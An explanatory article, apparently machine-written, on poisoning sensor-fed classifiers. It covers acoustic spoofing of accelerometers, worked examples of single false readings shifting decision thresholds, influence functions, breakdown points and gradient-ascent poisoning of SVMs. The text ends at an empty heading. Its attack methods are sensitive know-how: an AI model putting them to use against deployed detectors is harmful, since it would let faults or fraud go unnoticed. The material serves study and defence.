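# Data poisoning of classifiers through spoofed sensor inputs

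## How classifiers learn from sensor data, and how that data can be falsified

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data to change what a machine-learning model learns. The model is often a classifier, a learned rule that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a classifier may label a message as spam or legitimate, a network connection as normal or an intrusion, or a machine as healthy or faulty. According to the US standards institute NIST (2025), the first known poisoning attack, in 2006, targeted software that generates signatures for computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008.

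Classifiers that take their inputs from physical sensors can be attacked without breaking into a computer. For example, anybody who can hold a heater next to a thermometer can change what it records. A spoofed input is a false reading that someone produces on purpose, either with a physical signal or by tampering with the device or its connection. Some spoofed inputs cause only one wrong answer, but those that end up in the training data keep causing wrong answers for as long as the model is in use.

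### Training points, loss and the decision boundary

An accelerometer bolted to a water pump, for example, measures the pump's acceleration. Software condenses each minute of its output into two numbers, called features, which give the strength of the vibration and its main frequency. A technician labels each minute "normal" or "faulty". The features and label for one minute make one training point.

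Plotted on paper, the normal minutes form one cloud and the faulty minutes another, probably with some overlap. Training puts a line between them. The simplest kind of classifier computes a score from the two features x₁ and x₂,

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b,

and answers "faulty" when the score is positive and "normal" when it is negative. The inputs that score exactly zero make up the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the classifier switches from one class to the other. Here it is a straight line, and the three numbers w₁, w₂ and b fix its position.

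To choose those three numbers, the training algorithm needs a measure of failure. This is the loss, a number that says how badly the model fits its training points. Let y stand for the label, +1 for faulty and −1 for normal. A common choice, the squared error, charges (f(x) − y)² for each point. A faulty minute with a score of 0.8 costs 0.04. A faulty minute with a score of −0.5 lies on the wrong side of the boundary and costs 2.25. Training looks for the rule with the smallest total, usually with a surcharge for complicated rules:

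f* = argmin over f of Σ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + λρ(f)

Here ℓ is the loss on one point, ρ(f) measures how complicated the rule is, and λ sets the weight given to ρ(f). Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) put the learning problem in this form in *The security of machine learning*.

Every training point contributes a term to the sum, so every point can shift the boundary, and the formula treats genuine and planted points alike. The procedure assumes stationarity, which means that the data the classifier will later encounter come from the same distribution as its training data, so a rule that does well on the training data will also do well on the later data. An attacker who supplies some of the training points can easily break that assumption. Barreno and colleagues call learning when stationarity fails "the crux of the secure learning problem".

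### From the physical signal to the training set

The accelerometer on the pump contains a tiny mass on springs. When the pump shakes, the mass moves, and the chip converts the movement into a voltage. An amplifier enlarges the voltage, a low-pass filter removes the fast oscillations, and a converter samples the remaining signal at intervals and records each sample as a number. A wire or radio link carries the numbers to a computer, which calculates the features and stores them. A label is added immediately or months later. If the operator retrains the classifier, which means updating the deployed model with data collected while it operates, the stored minute of data becomes a training point for the next version.

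An attacker could interfere at almost any step. *On Sensor Security in the Era of IoT and CPS* (Panoff, Dutta and colleagues, 2020) sorts the possible attacks by stage. The simplest is to change the quantity that the sensor measures, for example by warming the air around a smart home's thermometer so that the whole house appears hotter than it is. Lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, is vulnerable in the same way. Researchers shone a laser of the right wavelength at a lidar sensor and made it register walls that did not exist. A subtler attack uses a kind of signal that the sensor was not designed to detect. In one experiment described in the paper, a laser beam whose power followed recorded speech made a microphone 110 metres away register spoken words. At later stages, an attacker can take over the device itself or falsify the messages between sensor and computer.

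Once a reading is stored, an attacker can falsify it without spoofing the sensor. An intruder with access to the database can edit features, delete rows or swap labels. Gupta and Passerone's survey of camera and lidar systems in self-driving vehicles, in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), treats the stored data and the interfaces that collect it as a single attack surface and lists interception during collection among the ways to poison a model. But the sensor is often the only part an attacker can reach. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) explains that an attacker usually cannot access an existing training database but may be able to provide new training data. A sensor in a public place gives an attacker a way to do this because it accepts new data all day.

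### Sound that an accelerometer records as motion

The accelerometer also happens to be the subject of one of the most thorough studies of physical spoofing. Trippel, Weisse and colleagues, in *WALNUT* (2017), asked whether sound alone could control the numbers that such a sensor reports. Sound is a pressure wave, and a pressure wave pushes on the little mass just as motion does. The effect is negligible at most pitches. At the resonant frequency of the mass and its springs, it becomes large. The researchers modelled the sensor's output ŝ(t) as a plain sum,

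ŝ(t) = s(t) + A₁ · sₐ(t),

in which s(t) is the true acceleration, sₐ(t) the acceleration due to the sound, and A₁ a factor that is greatest at resonance. To check this, they put an accelerometer on a platform vibrating 70 times a second and switched a tone on and off above it. The recorded signal was the sum of the two, as the model predicts.

A well-designed chip would still filter out the false signal, because the tone oscillates far faster than any motion the sensor is meant to measure. In some chips, however, the low-pass filter does not fully block the resonant frequency. The converter then samples the oscillation too slowly, and the samples trace a false, slow oscillation, an effect called aliasing. In other chips, the amplifier cannot handle so large a signal and clips its peaks unevenly. This creates a constant offset, which passes through even a good filter and looks like steady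 acceleration.

Trippel and colleagues tested two specimens each of 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers, in a sound-proofed chamber with a loudspeaker ten centimetres away playing at about 110 decibels. Fifteen models showed the filter weakness and thirteen the amplifier weakness; many had both. The two specimens of each model behaved identically, so an attacker could study a purchased copy and use the findings against somebody else's device. The researchers could control the output of digital sensors through the filter weakness for only a second or two, because those sensors do not sample at perfectly regular times. They could maintain control indefinitely through the amplifier weakness, and they made the plotted output spell the word "WALNUT".

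The researchers then tested finished products. A music file played through a smartphone's own speaker falsified the readings of the phone's accelerometer, which an app was using to steer a toy car by the phone's tilt. Spoofing a Fitbit One, a clip-on fitness tracker, did not require fine control. The researchers played a tone at the resonant frequency of its accelerometer for about 40 minutes while the device lay still, and it logged 2,100 steps. A rewards website credited 21 points to an account for these steps, but the team did not redeem the points.

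It is less clear how far this carries over to a pump in a plant room. *MEMS Accelerometer Hardware Design Flaws (Update A)* (2017), an alert from the US government's industrial cybersecurity team, ICS-CERT, reports that four of the five manufacturers had validated the flaws. It also says that an attacker would probably have to be close to the device, and that the consequences depend on how the host device uses the readings. Analog Devices, one of the four, replied that users should expect reliable operation if they manage mounting, housing, filtering and data processing properly. The company has an interest in defending its product, but its reply fits the experiments, in which a phone's casing slightly shifted the resonant frequency and could weaken the effect. The chips also date from 2017 or earlier, and a second manufacturer, InvenSense, told ICS-CERT that its successive generations had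 become less sensitive to vibration. The study does establish that software has no good reason to assume a sensor's output is accurate.

### Poisoning and evasion

The experiment gave the Fitbit a false record but did not change its step-counting rule, so the next count would be correct once the speaker was turned off. If that rule had been a trained classifier, the experiment would have been evasion, which means falsifying an input to an already trained model without changing the model. In poisoning, the false reading enters the training data and moves the classifier's boundary, so the classifier can later misclassify readings that nobody has tampered with.

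This distinction is the first of three in the classification of attacks that most later work builds on. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, proposed it, and the same group extended it in 2010. They call an attack causative if it alters the training process through the training data, which covers poisoning, and exploratory if it leaves training alone, which covers evasion. A second axis concerns the kind of error. Integrity attacks make the classifier pass something harmful as harmless, a false negative; availability attacks make it reject so much that is harmless that it becomes useless. The third axis is specificity, and it runs from targeted attacks on one input or a few to indiscriminate attacks on a broad class of inputs. The group stresses that this axis is really a spectrum. The axes are independent, which gives eight combinations. Four of them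 are forms of poisoning, and for the pump they would look like this:

| | Missed faults (integrity) | False alarms (availability) |
|---|---|---|
| **Targeted** | Worn bearings pass as normal; other faults still raise the alarm | The alarm sounds whenever one particular pump starts up |
| **Indiscriminate** | Faults of many kinds pass as normal | The alarm sounds so often that the staff switch it off |

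*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes two attacks tested on a spam filter called SpamBayes. In the "dictionary" attack, the attacker sends spam stuffed with tens of thousands of ordinary words. The filter trains on it, comes to associate those words with spam, and starts to block legitimate mail in general. In the "focused" attack, the attacker guesses some of the words in one expected message, such as a competitor's bid, and sends spam containing only those words. The filter then tends to block that message. Both attacks worked well when the attacker controlled a small percentage of the training set.

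Usage has since shifted somewhat. NIST calls an attack that degrades the model on all inputs "availability poisoning" and classes targeted poisoning as an integrity attack, which merges two of the original axes. This is convenient, but it seems better to keep the axes separate, because the merger leaves out the attack in the lower left-hand cell of the table, which makes a detector miss faults in general. Indiscriminate poisoning is meant to raise the error rate on inputs in general, while targeted poisoning is meant to change the result only for chosen inputs or one chosen class. A backdoor is a special case of targeted poisoning in which the model gives a chosen answer whenever the input contains a set pattern, called the trigger. The attacker has to act twice, first on the training data and later on the input that will carry the trigger.

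### When a false reading becomes a training point

Spoofing a sensor poisons a classifier only if the operator keeps the reading for training and the reading receives a label that serves the attacker. Barreno and colleagues make the first point about spam, arguing that the main limitation on an attacker who wants to mis-train a filter is making sure it retrains on the planted messages before the real campaign begins. An attacker with a loudspeaker beside the pump cannot poison a classifier that its makers train once, in a laboratory, and never update, but can still evade it.

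The effect of a spoofed reading also depends, less obviously, on its label. Suppose an attacker uses sound to make a healthy pump appear to vibrate heavily, and the plant keeps the reading as training data. If the existing classifier labels the reading, it will label it "faulty". This matches what the model already predicts for heavy vibration, so retraining hardly moves the boundary. But if a technician opens the pump, finds nothing wrong and labels the reading "normal", retraining pushes the boundary outwards, towards readings that come from pumps about to fail. Careful labelling therefore helps the attacker, because it attaches a correct label to false sensor data.

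One might hope to block this by retraining only on readings that the current model accepts as normal. Barreno and colleagues analysed such a scheme in 2006. Their detector classes a reading as normal if it lies within a fixed distance R of the average of all its training points, and it admits only such readings to the next round of training. The attacker wants it to accept some reading well outside that sphere. His best plan is to place points right at the edge, on the side facing the goal. Each one passes the check and drags the average a little towards the goal, and the sphere moves with it, so that the next point can go slightly further out. If the detector starts with N honest points, then moving the centre by D radii takes at least

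N(e^D − 1)

false points. With 1,000 honest points, that comes to about 650 for half a radius, 1,720 for one radius and 6,390 for two. So the check can be walked around, but the price climbs exponentially with distance. These figures assume that every new reading comes from the attacker; honest readings arriving in between would presumably raise the price further.

### What decides the strength of an attack

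Those calculations depend on the proportion of false points, usually measured as the poisoning fraction, the share of training points that the attacker controls. In a classical 1993 result, which Barreno and colleagues restate, Kearns and Li showed that an attacker with arbitrary control over a fraction ε/(1 + ε) of the training points can in general prevent a learner from keeping its error rate below ε. For a target of 5 per cent errors, the fraction is about 4.8 per cent. This worst-case result concerns the overall error rate, and an attacker who targets a single input may need far fewer points. Gupta and Passerone describe the attacker's problem as adding a limited number of points to the training set to do the most damage, while keeping the set close enough to the original to pass validation checks. They note that degrading a whole model typically takes broader access to the data than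 a targeted attack, which can succeed with a few well-chosen points.

The effect of a few poisoned points depends on what values the attacker can give them. Under squared error, a point's loss grows with the square of its distance from the model's prediction, so one extreme reading can outweigh many plausible ones. Hardware and software often rule out extreme readings. A thermometer has a maximum reading, a program may discard values beyond some limit, and a loudspeaker can shake a sensing mass only so hard. The permitted feature range therefore limits each point's influence, and two attacks with the same poisoning fraction may differ greatly in effect.

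Attackers also differ in how much control they have over labels. An attacker who can set the labels can flip them on genuine readings, though NIST observes that this crude method may require poisoning a large percentage of the data to degrade a model overall. An attacker who can't set the labels can falsify only the features, which is called clean-label poisoning. Clean-label backdoor attacks typically need more poisoned points than backdoor attacks that also change labels. Still, clean-label poisoning is the more realistic threat for most sensors, because someone who can play a tone at a device seldom has access to the maintenance log that supplies the labels.

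Finally, attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack he knows the training data and the model in full, in a black-box attack he knows almost nothing, and gray-box attacks fall in between. Many published results deliberately assume a knowledgeable attacker. Barreno and colleagues say they would rather overestimate an attacker than underestimate him. The results are therefore best read as showing how bad things could get. Real attackers may use cruder methods. NIST reports a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain. They found 100 deliberate attempts at evasion, which relied on cropping, masking or blurring images and required no mathematics.

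### Incidents outside the laboratory

People falsify sensor data to make money. According to NIST, the identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts in the second half of 2020 to fool the face recognition that several US states used in paying unemployment benefits. Applicants wore masks, held up pictures or videos of other people, or used deepfakes. Federal prosecutors say a man in New Jersey later used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same company's checks, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. Panoff and colleagues write that false or jammed satellite-navigation signals are believed to have caused several ship collisions.

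In all these cases the false signal acted on a system already in use. The face-recognition frauds were evasion, and the ships' receivers were spoofed or jammed. Huang and colleagues noted in 2011 that known attacks on deployed spam filters were also mostly attempts to evade them, though poisoning was the more interesting subject for researchers. None of these incidents is a documented poisoning of a deployed, sensor-fed classifier, and they leave open whether one has ever happened. They are also easier to notice than poisoning. A face-recognition fraud can leave behind a photograph of a man in a wig, whereas a boundary that moves outwards over months of retraining looks much like the normal ageing of a pump. Barreno and colleagues warned as early as 2006 that such gradual attacks may be difficult to detect.

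## One false temperature reading: a worked example

Shifting a boundary in small steps takes many false readings, but a single large one can be enough if the training rule averages its data and nothing limits the size of a reading. The example below is fictional and uses round numbers so that readers can check the arithmetic by hand.

A thermometer on a pump's housing supplies 98 training points, each a temperature in degrees Celsius with a label. The 49 readings labelled "safe" have a mean of 20 degrees, and the 49 labelled "fault" have a mean of 30. Both groups have a standard deviation of 2 degrees. Because temperature is the only feature, the decision boundary is a single temperature, the threshold. The classifier sets it midway between the two means, at 25 degrees, and labels anything hotter "fault". The threshold is two and a half standard deviations from either mean, so if the temperatures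 in each group follow a bell curve, the classifier misses about 0.6 per cent of faults and raises a false alarm on about 0.6 per cent of safe readings.

Now a false reading of 520 degrees enters the training data with the label "fault". Someone who tampered with the connection may simply have dropped the decimal point from 52.0. The mean of the fault readings becomes

(49 × 30 + 520) / 50 = 39.8 degrees,

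which is hotter than any genuine reading is likely to be. The midpoint between 20 and 39.8 is 29.9, so the threshold rises by 4.9 degrees and ends up almost on top of the genuine fault mean. About 48 per cent of genuine faults now fall below it and pass as safe. False alarms practically disappear, so an operator who judged the classifier by its false alarms would think it had improved. The poisoning fraction is one point in 99, or about 1 per cent. If safe and faulty conditions are equally common, the overall error rate rises from 0.6 to 24 per cent.

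### How far one reading moves the threshold

Let s be the mean of the safe readings, m the mean of the genuine fault readings, n the number of genuine fault readings and v the false reading. The threshold starts at (s + m)/2. Adding v changes the fault mean from m to (nm + v)/(n + 1), an increase of (v − m)/(n + 1). The threshold lies halfway between the two means, so it moves half as far:

shift = (v − m) / (2(n + 1))

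In the example, the shift is 490/100, or 4.9 degrees. It grows without limit, in proportion to the distance between the false reading and the genuine mean. A false reading below m makes the shift negative, which lowers the threshold and causes false alarms.

The damage depends on the spread of the readings and the gap between the classes, neither of which is in the formula. A shift of 4.9 degrees would be harmless if the two means were 100 degrees apart. To make the classifier miss half of all faults, an attacker has to raise the threshold to m, which takes a false reading above m by n + 1 times the gap between the means. Here that reading is 30 + 50 × 10 = 530 degrees.

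An attacker who alters existing readings faces much the same trade-off. Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) analysed a one-dimensional classifier of this kind in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* They showed that moving a fraction α of one class by a distance d shifts the threshold exactly as far as moving the whole class by αd. In the pump example, the false reading makes up 1/(n + 1) of the fault class, and the shift again depends only on that share multiplied by the distance.

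### A capped sensor, more data, and medians

If the sensor cannot report more than 50 degrees, the worst single reading raises the fault mean to 30.4 and the threshold to 25.2, and the classifier misses about 0.8 per cent of faults. The attacker would need 47 readings of 50 degrees, nearly a third of the training set, to push the threshold to 29.9. A range check in software gives similar protection if its limits are tight, but much less if they are loose. Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues point out in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018) that published attacks usually require only that a false point lie within the feasible range.

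A larger training set also protects against a fixed number of false readings, but not against a fixed fraction of them. With 4,900 readings per class and no cap, the reading of 520 moves the threshold only to 25.05, and missed faults rise from 0.62 to 0.67 per cent. A single reading would have to be about 48,000 degrees to move the threshold to 29.9, as before. But 100 readings of 520 degrees, again about 1 per cent of the training set, would also move it to 29.9. In a sensor network, an attacker who controls one sensor in a hundred contributes more false readings as the data set grows.

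Replacing the means with medians changes the result much more. The median of 49 fault readings is the 25th in order of size. Adding the false reading makes 50, so the median moves to midway between the 25th and the 26th. Near the middle of the group, neighbouring readings are about 0.1 degrees apart, so the median rises by roughly 0.05 degrees and the threshold by less than 0.03. A false reading of 52, 520 or five million has the same effect, because it counts only as one more reading on the hot side. On clean, bell-shaped data, however, a median is less precise than a mean, with a standard error about a quarter larger.

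### Trained classifiers: squared error and hinge loss

One common kind of training produces the midpoint rule. Mehra and colleagues derive that a linear classifier trained on one feature with squared error puts its threshold exactly midway between the class means if the classes are equal in size. The 50th fault reading makes the classes unequal in size. Squared error then gives a threshold of 27.5, and the classifier misses about 10 per cent of faults.

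That is less than 48 per cent, but the harm is still surprising, because a temperature of 520 labelled "fault" agrees with what the classifier already predicts. Suppose the score is f(x) = (x − 25)/5, which gives −1 at 20 degrees and +1 at 30. The false reading scores 99. Squared error penalises any departure from the target of +1, even in the right direction, so this reading has a squared error of 98², or 9,604. Training flattens the line to reduce that error, which also moves the threshold.

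Support vector machines (SVMs), which look for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes, use a different charge, the hinge loss:

ℓ = max(0, 1 − y·f(x))

Here y is +1 for a fault and −1 for a safe reading. The loss is zero when a point is on the side that matches its label and its score has an absolute value of at least 1. Beyond that margin, a small change in the classifier leaves the loss at zero, so the point has no effect on training. The reading of 520 labelled "fault" is far beyond the margin, so retraining returns the same classifier.

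With the label "safe", the same reading has a loss of 100. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) describes how training points pull on the weights of a linear classifier. Each point short of the margin pulls by a constant times its own feature values, and every other point contributes nothing. In this example, with temperatures measured from 25 degrees, the false reading pulls on the slope with a strength of 495. The 98 genuine readings lie 5 degrees from the midpoint on average, so even if all of them pulled the other way, their total would be only 490. The classifier with the lowest total loss gives every temperature a score of −1. Its loss is 98, with 2 from each of the 49 genuine faults and none from the other readings. Keeping the old rule would give a loss of 100 on the false reading alone. The retrained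 classifier therefore labels every temperature "safe".

The table shows the threshold and the share of genuine faults missed after one false reading of 520 degrees enters the original 98.

| Training rule | False reading labelled "fault" | False reading labelled "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of means | 29.9 degrees; 48% missed | 30.0 degrees; 50% missed |
| Squared error | 27.5 degrees; 10% missed | Always "safe"; 100% missed |
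| Hinge loss | 25.0 degrees; 0.6% missed | Always "safe"; 100% missed |
| Midpoint of medians | Just over 25.0 degrees; 0.6% missed | Just over 25.0 degrees; 0.6% missed |

The false reading's label has little effect on the midpoint rule but a large effect on an SVM trained with hinge loss. The reading ruins the SVM only if someone labels it "safe", as a technician might after finding the pump healthy.

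### Which data sets resist a few false points

The hinge loss still has no upper limit for points on the wrong side, so the permitted range matters as much as it did for the means. Suya, Zhang and colleagues worked out the strongest possible attack on a simplified version of this problem in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023). They assumed two bell-shaped classes on one feature, a hinge loss, and readings confined to a fixed range. The slope is fixed in size, so training sets only the threshold and which side of it counts as "fault". They proved that the attacker can always do the most damage by placing mislabelled points at the two ends of the range.

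The theorem can be applied directly to the pump, with one false reading for every 98 genuine ones and a slope of one unit of score per degree. If readings cannot exceed 50 degrees, the worst attack moves the threshold by about 0.4 degrees, and the classifier misses about 1 per cent of faults. Widening the range makes no difference at first, because with a fixed slope every point on the wrong side has the same effect on the threshold, however far away it is. But once the range extends about 585 degrees either side of the midpoint, the rule with the lowest training loss swaps the classes and labels the hot side safe, which raises the error rate to more than 99 per cent. When training can also choose the slope, as in the table, the line becomes flat instead.

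In general, a data set resists poisoning better when its classes are far apart and vary little, and when the attacker can only insert points within a narrow range. Suya and colleagues tested this by running the best known attacks against linear SVMs, adding false points equal to 3 per cent of the clean data. The error rate rose by 2.7 percentage points for images of the handwritten digits 6 and 9, and by 31.9 points for the Enron collection of spam and legitimate emails. The gap between the classes, measured along the direction that the classifier uses, was about a quarter of the permitted range for the digits and about a hundredth for the emails. The researchers call this a correlation and leave the causal question to future work, but it matches what we would expect from the arithmetic. The error rate before poisoning was a poor guide to vulnerability. A filtered version of the Enron data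 started with only 0.2 per cent errors and was just as vulnerable.

### Influence functions

For a model with thousands of parameters, nobody can write down the shift as neatly as for a threshold. Retraining with and without a point gives the exact answer but takes too long to repeat for every point. Statisticians have used an approximation called the influence function since the 1970s, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted it to modern machine learning. Let θ̂ stand for the parameters that minimise the average loss over n training points. Adding one more point z changes them by about

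Δθ ≈ −(1/n) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ̂)

The last factor, ∇L(z, θ̂), is the gradient of the new point's loss. It gives the direction of parameter change that would raise that loss fastest, and the rate of increase. The minus sign reverses the direction because training lowers the loss. The gradient is large for a badly fitted point and near zero for one the model already fits well, so adding a well-fitted point has little effect on the model.

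H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that measures how sharply the average loss on the existing points rises when the parameters move away from their best values. Koh and Liang describe its role as the "resistance" of the other training points. Its inverse is large in directions where the existing data vary little, because moving the parameters in those directions barely raises the loss on those points. A false point therefore has more effect when it shifts the parameters in those directions than in directions where the data vary more. The factor 1/n is the weight of one point among n.

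The formula works well for the fault mean in the pump example, which is the value that minimises the squared distance to the 49 genuine readings. It predicts that the false reading will raise the mean by 490/49 = 10 degrees, and the true figure is 9.8. Koh and Liang tested a much larger case, a classifier for handwritten digits trained on 55,000 images. They removed in turn each of the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence on one test image, and the predicted changes in loss were similarly close to the actual ones.

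They also used the formula to find damaging changes to training data. Their model told dogs from fish using features from a large image-recognition network, and had 1,800 training images. For each of 591 test images that the model classified correctly, they looked for an invisible alteration to one training image that would reverse the answer, and found one for 335 of them (57 per cent). When they altered ten training images for each test image, they reversed all but one of the answers. The alterations barely changed the pixels, but they moved the features about as far as a typical training image lies from the centre of its class. They moved the training images in directions of low variance, where the other images did little to constrain the classifier. A limit on pixel values therefore gives little protection if a small change in pixels can cause a large change in features.

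### When the approximation fails

The influence function is a derivative, so it describes an infinitesimal change in a point's weight. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that it can fail when retraining would move the parameters far from where they started. Extreme readings cause such large changes. The pump's squared-error classifier has a slope of 0.172 per degree before the attack. For the reading of 520 labelled "fault", the formula predicts that the slope will fall by 14.7, which would make it negative and reverse the classifier. The slope actually falls by 0.168. The prediction is about 87 times too large because H describes only the old data and omits the resistance that the false reading adds when it joins the training set.

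The error is in the opposite direction when someone searches a poisoned training set for the false reading. Removing that reading would raise the slope by 0.168, but the influence function predicts a rise of only 0.002. An extreme point can pull the model so close to itself that its own loss looks normal. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) shows that this underestimation is typical when a model has about as many parameters as training points, or more. The paper's correction divides the estimate by 1 − h, where h is the point's leverage, a measure of how much it controls the model's fit at its own location. The corrected estimate is exact for squared error. Rubinstein and Hopkins also added one mislabelled picture of a car to the training data of a classifier that separates cars from trucks. The ordinary influence function tended to underestimate the effect of removing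 such pictures, while the corrected version came much closer.

The hinge loss causes a separate problem because it has a kink and its second derivative is zero everywhere else. When Koh and Liang tried the formula on an SVM that separated 1s from 7s, it greatly overestimated the influence of single points. They fixed this by replacing the kink with a smooth curve for the calculation, and the correlation between predicted and actual changes reached 0.95.

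Deep neural networks are harder still. Kreer, Wu and Adam (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, note that their Hessians often have no inverse, so the formula cannot be applied as it stands. Koh and Liang added a small constant to the Hessian to get around this, and reached a correlation of 0.86 on a tiny network with 2,616 parameters. But *Newfluence* (2025) cites later experiments in which influence functions were often inaccurate for deep networks.

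*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out that the formula also misses any interaction between false points, because it estimates a group's effect by adding up the effects of its members. This matters little for the midpoint rule, where two readings of 520 move the threshold by 9.6 degrees and doubling the effect of one gives 9.8. Under squared error, each extreme point changes the leverage of the others, so adding up their effects can give a badly wrong estimate.

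### The breakdown point

Influence functions deal with very small amounts of bad data. For large amounts, robust statistics (the study of estimates that tolerate bad data) uses the breakdown point, which is the smallest fraction of bad data that can push an estimate beyond any limit. *Finite sample breakdown point of multivariate regression depth median* (Zuo, 2020) traces the idea to Hodges in 1967 and the version for samples of fixed size to Donoho and Huber in 1983. If an attacker adds k arbitrary values to n genuine ones, the breakdown point is the smallest k/(n + k) at which the estimate can become arbitrarily large. A second version counts replaced values instead of added ones.

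A mean breaks down with a single added value, so its breakdown point is 1/(n + 1). For the 49 fault readings that is 2 per cent, and it approaches zero as the data grow. A median breaks down only when there are as many false values as genuine ones, so its breakdown point is 1/2. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) calls the mean's breakdown point the worst possible. It also notes that a rule that always returns the same answer, whatever the data, has a perfect breakdown point of 1, which is a reason not to judge an estimate by its breakdown point alone.

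The median's advantage shrinks in models with many features. The breakdown point of squared-error regression tends to zero, like the mean's. Zuo studied a median-like alternative for fitting lines and planes, which can withstand up to a third of the data being bad in very large samples. He found that it can withstand much less when there are few points and many features.

An estimate can also do a lot of harm without breaking down. If an attacker adds 48 false readings to the 49 genuine faults, the median is still a genuine reading, but the hottest one, at around 34.5 degrees. The threshold then rises to about 27.2 degrees, and the classifier misses about 8 per cent of faults. Readings capped at 50 degrees can never push the mean to infinity, so by the strict definition the mean never breaks down, but 47 false readings at the cap make the classifier miss nearly half of all faults.

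For classifiers, a more useful test is whether the output still depends on the genuine data. Kanamori, Fujiwara and Takeda (2014), in *Breakdown Point of Robust Support Vector Machine*, define the breakdown point as the largest amount of contamination at which the trained classifier still gives information about the uncontaminated data. They explain that the ordinary SVM is sensitive to outliers because its hinge loss is unbounded. In the pump example, one reading of 520 labelled "safe" breaks the classifier, because it then gives the same answer at every temperature.

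## A support vector machine damaged by one handwritten digit

One false reading could wreck the pump's SVM because nothing kept the temperature readings within a plausible range. An image can't contain such an extreme value, since every pixel lies between black and white. In 2012, Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov showed in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* that a single false image can still do a lot of damage if an attacker chooses its pixels well. In the runs they picked as examples, one added image raised an SVM's error rate on handwritten digits from 2–5 per cent to 15–20 per cent. The International Conference on Machine Learning gave the paper its Test of Time award ten years later. The committee considered it one of the earliest and most impactful papers on poisoning, according to AIhub's *#ICML2022 Test of Time award announced* (2022).

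### Two problems, one inside the other

Training an SVM is itself an optimisation problem. For a linear SVM, the learner looks for the weights w and the offset b that minimise

½‖w‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

The sum is the hinge loss over all training points. The first term keeps the weights small, which widens the margin. The constant C scales the penalty for points that fall short of the margin, and Biggio and colleagues used C = 1.

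The attacker adds one training point and fixes its label in advance. The attacker then looks for the features x_c that maximise the finished classifier's hinge loss on a validation set, a separate collection of clean, labelled examples:

maximise over x_c: L(x_c) = Σₖ max(0, 1 − yₖ f_c(xₖ))

Here f_c is the SVM that the learner gets by solving the first problem on the training data plus the false point. The attacker cannot set f_c directly, and each candidate x_c requires training a new SVM. Together, the two problems form a bilevel problem. Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021), in *The Hammer and the Nut*, point out that targeted poisoning has the same structure and changes only the attacker's objective.

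The attacker's goal is to raise the number of errors. But that number stays constant while the boundary moves a little, then jumps when the boundary crosses a point, so the attacker can't use it to decide which way to move x_c. The hinge loss is more useful because it rises steadily as points approach the boundary and cross it.

### Predicting how the boundary responds

A trained SVM can be written as a weighted sum over its training points:

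f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b

K measures the similarity of two points. For a linear SVM it is the dot product, which multiplies the points feature by feature and adds up the results. The weight αᵢ, between 0 and C, sets how strongly point i influences the classifier.

After training, points beyond the margin must have a weight of 0 because, as in the pump example, they don't affect the boundary. Points that fall short of the margin must have the full weight C, and only points exactly on it can have a weight in between. The total weight must also be the same for both classes, so that Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0.

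These optimality conditions let the attacker predict the result of retraining. If the false point moves by a tiny amount, the points on the margin have to stay on it, and the two classes have to stay in balance. Writing s for the points on the margin and c for the false point, this gives

y_sᵀ Δα_s = 0

Q_ss Δα_s + y_s Δb = −α_c ΔQ_sc

The first line preserves the balance and the second keeps each margin point in place. Q_ss contains the similarities among the margin points, and ΔQ_sc is the change in their similarity to the false point, with signs that depend on the labels. The unknowns are the changes in the margin points' weights, Δα_s, and in the offset, Δb. There are as many linear equations as unknowns, so a computer can solve them quickly.

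In a made-up example, the genuine training points are (1, 0) and (0.5, 3), labeled positive, and (−1, 0), labeled negative. The attacker adds a copy of (0.5, 3) labeled negative. Training with C = 1 gives f(x) = x₁, so the boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 0. The points (1, 0) and (−1, 0) lie on the margin. The genuine point at (0.5, 3) scores 0.5, so it is still on the correct side.

If the attacker moves the false copy slightly left or right, the classifier stays the same because the weights of the two margin points change just enough to cancel the move. If the attacker moves it up by 0.2, the classifier becomes f(x) = x₁ − 0.2x₂, which gives the genuine point at (0.5, 3) a score of −0.1 and misclassifies it. The equations predict both results exactly.

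The same calculation works for each validation point. Its score changes because its similarity to the false point changes and because the margin points' weights and the offset change. Adding these effects over all validation points with a positive loss gives the gradient of L, the direction in which moving the false point raises the loss fastest.

### Why the attack climbs in small steps

No formula gives the best position for the false point, because L is not convex and can have many separate peaks. Trying every position is infeasible for images, since an image of 784 pixels would have 2⁷⁸⁴ versions even if each pixel could only be black or white. Biggio and colleagues therefore used gradient ascent, which moves the false point a short way along the gradient, retrains the SVM, computes a new gradient and repeats until the loss stops rising. This finds a peak, though not necessarily the highest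 one.

The steps have to be small because the equations hold only while every point stays in its group (beyond the margin, on it or short of it). In the made-up case, the false point reaches the margin at a height of about 3.44, where its weight starts to change and the equations no longer apply as they stand. The researchers used a small fixed step because it is hard to work out in advance how far the point can safely move. After each step, they updated the previous SVM instead of training a new one.

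The starting point also matters, because if the false point moves beyond the margin on its own label's side, its weight falls to 0 and the attack stalls. The researchers began each attack by copying a genuine example and switching the copy's label, which put it well on the wrong side of the boundary for its new label.

### A check in two dimensions

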